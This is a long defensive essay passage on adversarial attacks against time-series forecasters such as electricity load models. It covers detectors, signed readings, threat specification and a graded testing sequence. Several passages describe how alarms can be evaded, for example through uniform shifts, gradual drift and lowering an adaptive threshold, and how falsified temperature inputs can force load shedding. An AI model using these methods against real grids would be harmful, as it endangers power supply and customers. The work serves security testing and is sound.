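This experiment doesn't report the error under attack before adversarial training. Tests on three other data sets do, all with an autoencoder alarm:

| Data | Before: clean | Before: attacked | After: clean | After: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco traffic | 0.0121 | 0.0692 | 0.0127 | 0.0655 |
| River flow | 10.62 | 12.06 | 7.35 | 10.10 |
| US births | 379.1 | 380.3 | 366.1 | 367.2 |

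The error under attack fell in every case, but on river flow and births it fell because the clean forecasts improved. On river flow, the attack added 1.44 to the error before training and 2.75 after it. Training noticeably reduced the damage only on traffic, by about 8 per cent.

An informed attacker can also use a stronger attack than the one used in training. Anand and Pappas's model-free attack scales the window up or down until the forecast error is just inside the alarm threshold. On models without adversarial training, it raised the traffic error to 0.261, compared with 0.069 for the gradient attack, and the births error to 922, compared with 380. They don't report how adversarially trained models perform against it on these data sets. Both attacks alter whole recorded windows and use the true outcomes, so either would be harder for a live attacker to carry out.

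Operators can also check whether the model's internal equations are stable. The mathematical analysis shows that if they are unstable, small input changes can grow exponentially with the length of the window or the horizon. In a simple linear predictor trained on a noisy sine wave, the error under attack rose with both.

### Alarms that use only recent data

A detector that needs only the current window suits an operator who keeps little history. *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* proposes one for pretrained forecasters, which accept windows of different lengths. It splits the window into parts, such as the odd and even positions, forecasts from each part and compares the forecasts. An attack designed for the full window should work less well on the parts and affect them differently. The operator uses a small set of clean windows to set the threshold for disagreement between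 forecasts. Each check requires a few extra forecasts.

With TimesFM on hourly electricity use in northern Illinois, the detector missed 1 per cent of attacks and raised false alarms on 3.9 per cent of clean windows, although the researchers had set the false-alarm rate to 1 per cent. Across the main tests, false alarms ranged from 0 to 7.2 per cent and missed attacks from 0 to 8.7 per cent. Roughly 30 per cent of the missed attacks they examined did no harm. At a false-alarm rate of 3.9 per cent, an hourly forecaster would get about 28 false alarms a month. If one window in a hundred is under attack, only about a fifth of the alarms would correspond to attacks.

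The researchers say that choosing at random how to split the window makes the detector hard to evade. They tested this with an attack that changes only 40 per cent of the readings, and the detector caught it slightly more often than the original attack. But the test attack wasn't designed to make the forecasts from the parts agree. An attacker who wanted them to agree could raise every reading by the same amount. Forecasts from the odd and even positions would then rise together, and the detector's main measure, correlation, isn't affected by changes in level. Its two alternative measures use the distance between the forecasts, which also stays the same if both rise equally. The uniform shift that an online attacker can sustain may therefore be the hardest attack for this detector to detect, while a sudden change to one reading should be among the easiest, because it enters only one of the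 parts. The low detector scores that Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues report for their own attack don't show whether this is so, because they come from a different kind of check.

The detector can also update its threshold by adding each accepted window's similarity score to the set behind the threshold and dropping the oldest score. This reduced missed attacks on all three data sets. In northern Illinois, they fell from 6.8 to 3.9 per cent, but false alarms rose from 1.0 to 2.9 per cent. The way the operator calculates the threshold affects what an attacker can do with the update, but the researchers didn't test this.

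If the threshold is the second-lowest score in the record, as in the initial calibration, the attacker can't lower it, because every score added to the record is at least as high as the current threshold. The threshold can only rise as low scores drop out, so false alarms tend to increase over a long run. If the operator instead fits a normal distribution to the scores, which the researchers also suggest, the attacker can lower the threshold. Suppose 100 scores have a mean of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.02. A 1 per cent false-alarm rate then puts the threshold at about 0.903. Ten accepted windows scoring 0.905 bring it down to about 0.891, and the next ten can score lower still.

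Simpler checks have the same weakness. Suppose an operator compares each reading with the average for the same hour over the past 30 days and raises an alarm at a difference of 5 units. An attacker who adds one more unit each week stays about 2 units above that average. After 20 weeks, her readings are 20 units too high and the alarm has never sounded. Comparing readings with a fixed reference, such as the same month last year, would catch her but also raise an alarm whenever demand really grew.

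### Signed readings and second sensors

A meter can use a secret key to sign each reading along with its time and a sequence number. The utility checks the signature when the reading arrives and again whenever the reading enters a look-back window. These checks detect readings altered in transit or later rewritten in the database. The sequence numbers reveal deleted and repeated readings.

Signing readings lets the operator enforce the assumption that past data cannot be changed. Su and colleagues measured a sharp drop in damage when they allowed only one change per reading. That drop roughly indicates how much signatures help against an intruder who already has access to the stored data.

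Signing meter readings requires replacing old meters and managing keys. An attacker can still corrupt the data before it is signed, by taking over the meter or changing the quantity it measures. *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* cites weaknesses in solar inverters that allow attackers to alter or fake their measurements. A compromised device that holds its own key will sign false readings. An attacker who switches on a heater doesn't need to compromise the meter, because it reports her extra demand correctly.

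A second, independent sensor helps against a compromised meter but not against the heater. Suppose a substation meter normally agrees with the sum of 40 household meters to within 1 per cent. An attacker who controls one household's meter can then add no more than about 1 per cent of the street's demand to its readings without causing a visible mismatch. That is about 40 per cent of an average household's use, which is a large error for that household but a small one in a forecast of the whole street.

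If the operator feeds the second sensor's readings into the forecaster, attackers gain another way in. In the electricity experiment of Liu, Park and colleagues, altering one related series raised the undefended forecaster's loss by 20 to 50 per cent, depending on the attack, even though the series being forecast had not been tampered with. Using the second sensor only to check the first avoids this. The two sensors also need separate connections and software, or one break-in will reach both.

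### Limiting what outsiders can learn

An attacker who doesn't know the model learns from its forecasts, so an operator can ration them, delay them or make them less precise. Suppose the three-weight forecaster is private and the attacker wants to know which way to move the newest reading. Raising it by 0.1 in one query and lowering it by 0.1 in another gives forecasts that differ by 0.16. If the operator rounds forecasts to whole units, the two forecasts differ in 16 per cent of such pairs, so the attacker needs about six pairs on average to see a difference. If the operator instead adds fresh random noise with a standard deviation of 1, the attacker needs about 310 pairs before the difference is twice its standard error, which takes six and a half days at four queries an hour.

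But the attacker's queries don't have to stay within the perturbation budget, because she isn't trying to hide them in the data stream. If she submits a window with the newest reading raised by 10, the forecast rises by 8, and neither rounding nor noise of that size hides the direction. To prevent this, the operator has to refuse made-up windows and forecast only from readings its own meters have signed. She can then test a change only by altering the real data, one trial per forecast.

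Delaying publication hinders an attacker who wants to move the forecast to a chosen value, because she needs the current forecast to know whether to raise or lower it. Delay, rounding and noise all inconvenience customers who plan around the forecast. None of them protects a forecaster whose weights are public, or stops an attacker who wants to raise demand forecasts and can guess, without any queries, that higher readings will do so.

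## How a defender should specify and test a limited-access attacker

Before an operator tests a defence, it has to decide which attacker the defence should stop and describe that attacker in enough detail for someone else to simulate the attack. For example, signing readings stops an attacker who edits them in the database, but not one who changes the quantity being measured by switching on a heater.

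### What the specification has to contain

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is a general taxonomy of attacks that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2025. It classifies attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Its list of six capabilities covers whether the attacker can control the training data, the test data, the model or the source code, whether they can query the model, and whether they can change the labels of training examples.

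An attacker who can alter readings sent over a meter's connection controls the forecaster's test data. If the operator retrains on recent readings, the attacker also controls some of the training data, including its labels, because each reading later becomes a value the model is trained to predict.

For a forecaster on a live stream, the specification needs entries beyond the six capabilities, none of which concerns timing. An attacker who has five minutes to choose each change and one who works on a finished recording both count as controlling the test data. The taxonomy also omits time series from its list of common data types, which includes images, text, audio, video and tables.

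| Entry | What to write down | Facts that settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Which channels the attacker sees, and since when | Who can tap the connection, open the database or download published data |
| Writing | Which channels she can change, and whether that includes stored values | Where each value travels and rests before the forecaster uses it |
| Delay | Whether she sees a value before she changes it, and how long she can hold it | Where she sits on the connection, and when late data raise an alarm |
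| Budget per value | The largest change to one reading | Range checks and second sensors |
| Budget over time | The largest total change in a day or month | Billing checks and alarms on running averages |
| Attack rate | The share of time steps at which she changes data | How long an intrusion lasts before someone finds it |
| Queries | How many per hour, and whether she can submit made-up windows | The rules of the forecasting service, and any public copy of the model |
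| Model knowledge | Weights, scaling constants and alarm thresholds | Who can read the files |
| Goal | Which errors help her, and at which hours | Who profits when the forecast is wrong |
| Time per step | How long she has to compute a change | The interval between readings and the permitted delay |

Each limit needs a supporting fact from the last column. If the operator can't find one, the entry should be "no limit". For example, assuming an attack rate of at most 10 per cent is reasonable only if something in the system would expose an attacker who exceeded that rate.

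The operator should fill in the table separately for each input, because the input an attacker can reach most easily may not be the quantity being forecast. In *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks*, Chen, Tan and colleagues (2019) attack electricity demand forecasts through the temperature data. In their scenario, the grid operator guards its own model but gets its weather forecasts from an outside service, and the attacker alters the forecast temperatures by a few degrees.

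A weather feed also gives the attacker more freedom than a meter does. The provider may issue a new forecast of tomorrow's 6 p.m. temperature every hour, so people expect the figure to change. The attacker can therefore alter the forecast for the same hour differently in each issue, which the rule of one consistent change per value would forbid.

Published specifications are often incomplete. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues state that their attacker knows the model and chooses when to act, but can't change the model's parameters, the training data or the anomaly detector. The condition on training data fails if the operator retrains the model on the stream the attacker is altering.

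The attacker's goal deserves more thought than it usually gets, because "make the forecasts worse" covers very different attacks. Joe and colleagues tested one that causes errors only during a chosen interval and tries to keep the outputs correct the rest of the time. Another maximises the difference between the largest error and the average error, so that the failure is sudden. On the steering task, this difference was about twice as large as when the attacker didn't aim for it. A utility that tests only for a higher average error could overlook an attacker who ruins the forecast for the evening peak and leaves the other hours alone.

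The rate of queries matters more than the number. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent attacks on classifiers typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries. At four queries an hour, 1,000 would take more than ten days, and by then every value in a 96-hour window would have been replaced. Attackers are also learning to get more from each query. *TSFAdv*, a framework for attacking forecasters that run as online services, analyses which input frequencies the model is most sensitive to, then uses this to guide its gradient estimates.

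The time available per step affects which kind of attack is possible. According to *ROOM*, a study of attacks under real-time constraints, an attacker can prepare a universal change in advance and apply it without computation when the data arrive, but it succeeds less often because it isn't tailored to the input. An attacker has plenty of time to compute a tailored change for an hourly meter, but may not for a camera feed. Joe and colleagues expect that dedicated hardware or a smaller prediction model would speed up their attack, so an operator shouldn't rely for long on the attacker's computer being too slow.

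### Six attackers, from weak to strong

A single attack gives one error figure, which doesn't show why the attack worked or how much more error a stronger attack would cause. The operator learns more by running a sequence of attackers, each with one more advantage than the last.

| Attacker | What the increase over the previous attacker measures |
|---|---|
| Random changes | The effect of noise, compared with no attack |
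| Greedy black-box | The value of choosing the direction of each change |
| Predictive black-box | The value of planning for later forecasts |
| Predictive white-box | The value of knowing the model |
| Clairvoyant, with one change per value | The value of knowing the future |
| Free rewriting of every window | The value of changing old readings and giving each window its own version |

Each comparison must change only one thing about the attacker. The greedy and predictive attackers should use the same estimates of coming outcomes, or the increase between them will also include the benefit of better forecasting. The last attacker should know as much about the future as the clairvoyant attacker, so that they differ only in the last attacker's freedom to rewrite data.

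Miermont and colleagues ran part of this sequence on mobile-network forecasts. They included an attacker with perfect foresight, partly to measure how much studies overestimate the damage when they let attackers see future data. None of their attackers planned for more than one forecast, so the results can't show what such planning would have added.

The operator should try some crude tampering alongside the random changes. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study of a commercial detector for phishing websites, in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 cases that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring, with no optimisation. An attacker on a meter's connection could use comparable tricks, such as freezing the last reading, replaying yesterday's data or adding a constant, all of which take almost no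 effort to test.

The three stronger online attacks also need versions that take the operator's defences into account. Wherever the specification gives the greedy and predictive attackers the alarm's rules, they choose changes that don't set it off. The field has a history of defences that passed weak tests and then failed. Vassilev and colleagues mention one team that defeated 13 published defences with attacks adapted to each.

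The safety margin should be based on the strongest online attacker, which for a tapped meter is the predictive white-box attacker. She uses every capability the specification allows but still has to act in time order. Basing the margin on a weaker attacker means assuming that nobody will plan ahead or obtain the model. If it is instead based on an attacker who can rewrite readings freely, the operator pays every day for protection against changes that a meter can't deliver. Su and colleagues found that such changes could raise the error almost seven times as much as consistent ones.

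The clairvoyant attack is still useful because it bounds how much the operator may have missed. Someone else may build a better predictive attack than the tester did, but no online attack can beat the best clairvoyant attack with the same write access. If the two results are close, a better online attack could gain little. If they are far apart, the operator can't tell whether the difference comes from knowledge of the future or from a poor predictive attack, and should add to the margin until it can.

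This reasoning depends on a good search for the clairvoyant attack. Gradient methods can miss the most damaging changes, so the result is an estimate, not a certified upper limit. If the clairvoyant attack does less damage than the predictive one, the search has failed, because the clairvoyant attacker could have made the same changes. To prevent this, the tester can start the clairvoyant search from the predictive attacker's changes and keep the search result only if it does more damage than they do. An online attacker can't choose between two plans after seeing the results, so the tester has to choose that attacker's method using earlier data.

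### Replaying the stream

Few operators will let anyone attack a forecaster that is in use, so most tests will replay recorded data. The replay needs two copies of the operator's whole system, one under attack and one receiving the original data. For each time step:

1. The tester shows the attacker the next reading and anything else that the specification lets her see.
2. The attacker returns a value. If she takes too long or exceeds a budget, the original reading goes through.
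3. Each copy adds its version of the reading to its stored data.
4. Each copy runs its checks, makes a forecast and takes the decision that depends on it.
5. On the operator's normal schedule, each copy retrains and recalibrates on its own stored data.

This order prevents the attacker from revising an earlier change and keeps her altered values in every later window. It also lets her changes affect scaling, alarm thresholds and retrained models.

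Information about the future can reach the attacker even if she cannot read ahead in the file. If the tester fills a gap in the record by averaging the values on either side, the filled value partly reveals the later one. Corrections that the grid operator published a month afterwards also give her information she would not have had. Weather inputs should be the forecasts available at the time, not the temperatures that followed. Chen and colleagues collected archived day-ahead forecasts for this purpose. The attacker's own forecasting model and any tuning of her settings must also use only earlier data.

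All six attackers should have the same limits on the size of each change, the total change and the attack rate. Free rewriting also needs a figure for the number of different versions of each reading, because changing 96 copies of one reading by 4 MW each does not use the same budget as changing one copy by 4 MW.

The tester should compare the two copies on the attacked steps and on the whole stream. Comparing them on the same steps separates the damage from the difficulty of the moments the attacker chose, which one copy's score on those steps can't do. The whole-stream comparison also includes forecast errors caused by readings altered earlier, so the replay should continue after the attack until the last altered reading has left the window, the training data and any model trained on it.

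If the attacker falsifies a reading, the tester should score forecasts against the original value. If she changes the quantity itself, for example by switching on heaters, the tester should score against the altered electricity demand, because the utility has to supply it.

A month of hourly forecasting produces 720 forecasts but covers only 30 evening peaks, and neighbouring forecasts share most of their inputs, so a difference between two attackers could come from a single unusual week. The tester should repeat the replay from several starting dates and in different seasons, and compare results by whole days or weeks rather than by individual forecasts.

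### From wrong forecasts to bad decisions

The same forecast error can be harmless or cause a blackout, depending on how the operator uses the forecast. Chen and colleagues traced the effects of their attack on the electricity supply, using hourly Swiss demand from January 2015 to May 2017. Demand was usually between 6,500 and 9,500 MW. Their recurrent network made day-ahead forecasts with an average error of 1.58 per cent.

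The attacker in the main experiments doesn't know the network's weights. She measures the effect of each temperature input with two queries, then raises or lowers the temperature to push the forecast the way she wants. Changes of at most 1°F moved some forecasts by more than 500 MW, and changes of up to 5°F caused errors above 1,200 MW.

The simulated grid operator uses these forecasts a day ahead to choose the cheapest set of generators that can meet the forecast demand plus a 3 per cent reserve. The next day, it has to meet the real demand with those generators. If it can't, it disconnects some customers (load shedding). At a forecast of 8,000 MW, the reserve is 240 MW, less than half the error that a change of 1°F could cause.

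Chen and colleagues simulated 122 days on a small standard test grid with 14 connection points. With clean forecasts, the operator never had to disconnect anyone. When the attacker knew the grid's layout and could change the temperatures for every load by up to 5°F, the operator had to disconnect customers on more than 100 days. Attacking the forecast for just one load forced disconnections on more than 40 days.

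The grid's generators could supply more than one and a half times the year's highest demand, but the false forecasts led the operator to leave generators off, or to choose a schedule that couldn't increase output quickly enough or would have overloaded a line. The simulation probably overstates the danger, because its operator can't start another generator during the day or buy power from a neighbouring country. But a test that measured only forecast error would have missed the most important result, that a reserve adequate for ordinary errors failed on most days under attack.

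The study also shows why the test sequence should separate the attacker's advantages. Its attacker can change temperatures throughout the input window, and the mathematical formulation limits only the size of the changes. The results don't show how much of the damage would remain if the attacker could alter only each new weather forecast as it arrived.

### An hourly load forecaster

Every number in this example is invented. A utility supplies a district with an average demand of 100 MW. Each hour, its forecaster reads the last 96 load readings and a temperature forecast, and predicts demand six hours ahead. The utility orders that much power and pays for a reserve in case demand is higher. It retrains the forecaster every week on the last 720 hours.

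The utility is worried about a device that a dishonest contractor could leave on the connection between its main meter and its data centre.

| Entry | This attacker (invented) | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | All load readings, past and present | The utility publishes old readings, and the device sees new ones |
| Writing | The newest load reading | She has no access to the database or the weather feed |
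| Delay | Sees each reading first and can hold it for 5 minutes | Later arrivals set off an alarm |
| Budget per value | 4 MW | A second meter would reveal a larger mismatch |
| Budget over time | 24 MWh a day, after increases and decreases cancel | The utility compares each day's total with customers' meters |
| Attack rate | No limit | Nobody inspects the connection |
| Queries | None, but she sees every hourly forecast | The utility publishes its forecasts and refuses made-up windows |
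| Model knowledge | Everything, including the alarm rules | Several contractors have had copies of the files |
| Goal | Forecasts that are too low, especially for the evening peak | She sells power at short notice when the utility runs short |
| Time per step | 5 minutes | The limit on delay |

Under the two budgets together, the attacker can lower six readings a day by the full 4 MW, or all 24 by 1 MW. She can also lower more than six by 4 MW if she raises others to keep the daily total within the limit.

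The black-box attackers in the test sequence train a surrogate on the published readings and forecasts, without access to the model files. The tester replays 30 days of attack followed by 37 clean days, the longest an altered reading can affect the retrained forecaster.

The utility wants enough reserve to cover the shortfall in 99 per cent of hours, and each megawatt of reserve costs €10 an hour. The table shows the results for the 30 days of attack.

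| Attacker (all figures invented) | Mean absolute error | Reserve needed | Extra cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 MW | 6.0 MW | |
| Random changes | 2.1 MW | 6.2 MW | €48 |
| Greedy black-box | 2.3 MW | 7.2 MW | €288 |
| Predictive black-box | 2.5 MW | 8.0 MW | €480 |
| Predictive white-box | 2.7 MW | 9.0 MW | €720 |
| Clairvoyant, with one change per value | 2.9 MW | 9.5 MW | €840 |
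| Free rewriting of every window | 4.4 MW | 16.0 MW | €2,400 |

The predictive white-box attacker raises the average error by 35 per cent but the necessary reserve by 50 per cent, because she concentrates on the hours when the utility is most likely to run short. Keeping the model secret would reduce the necessary reserve by at most 1 MW, and the contractors already have copies of it.

Knowing the future adds only another 0.5 MW. This is plausible because the attacker wants low forecasts whatever demand turns out to be, so she doesn't have to guess it. The utility should hold at least 9 MW. It might choose 9.5 MW, since the extra €120 a day is a low price for covering better online attacks that the tester didn't think of. Holding 16 MW would cost another €1,560 a day without protecting against anything more that this device could do.

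In the clean weeks after the attack, the attacked copy still needs 6.8 MW at first, because it has learned from readings that were too low. A tester who stopped on day 30 would have missed this effect.

The utility can also use these figures to decide whether to prevent the attack. If signing the readings inside the meter cost €200 a day, it would be cheaper than €720 of extra reserve and would make the device on the connection useless for changing data. The utility would then have to write a new specification for an attacker who can reach the weather feed, and run the sequence again.

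### Is limited access just secrecy?

Security engineers distrust any defence that fails once the attacker learns how the system works. The cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should remain safe even if the enemy captured the equipment. By that standard, assuming that an attacker sees only recent data seems mistaken, because older data can leak from a database.

The objection is right about the attacker's buffer. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues rely partly on operators keeping the history secure, and a single stolen backup would make that assumption false. Assuming that model weights, scaling constants and alarm thresholds stay secret carries the same risk. Miermont and colleagues suggest that operators restrict access to traffic measurements or add noise to those they expose, which would make the attacker's forecasts worse. That may be worth doing, but an operator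 shouldn't reduce its safety margin because of it.

Stealing data doesn't free the attacker from the limits imposed by the order of time. If she steals a utility's complete database on Monday night, she still has no readings from Tuesday. She may be able to forecast them better than before, but she can't look them up. She also can't change the readings the utility has already received by editing her stolen copy.

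The predictive white-box attacker should therefore get everything that could leak, including the full history, the model and the alarm rules. The test then remains valid even if the operator publishes all of these. The attacker's write access is a separate matter because it depends on locks, keys and passwords. If one of these fails, a particular entry in the specification changes, and the operator can test that case separately.

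Some systems don't have the usual order-of-time limits, or have them only in part.

Data revisions can give an attacker a second chance to alter past values. For example, a grid operator may publish a provisional figure for Monday and correct it on Thursday. If the forecaster then rereads Monday's value, an attacker who controls the correction can choose it knowing what happened on Tuesday and Wednesday. The replay should use each figure as it stood when each forecast was made, and count each correction as a new opportunity for the attacker to change the data.

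An intruder in the database can change old readings before every forecast, so free rewriting is a real threat, but she still doesn't know the future. The last attacker in the sequence can rewrite freely and also knows the future, so testing with her would overstate this threat. The tester should add an attacker who rewrites whole windows using only the data so far, and set the margin from that attacker's results.

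When the historical data are public, an attacker can read all of them, though her other limits remain. Anyone can download the Swiss demand figures that Chen and colleagues used. They describe an attacker with no access to the model or its forecasts, who trains a surrogate on historical data with the same features and uses it to decide how to alter the temperature inputs. In their tests, the altered temperatures misled the real forecaster too. An operator whose data are public should assume that the attacker has a good surrogate from the first day.

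Insiders know the model and the alarms, and sometimes they also know about upcoming events that will affect demand. An employee who knows that a steelworks will close for repairs on Thursday can predict a fall in demand that past readings would not reveal. A customer large enough to move the district's demand can plan such a fall herself. The tester should give these attackers the relevant schedules and hide everything else about the future.
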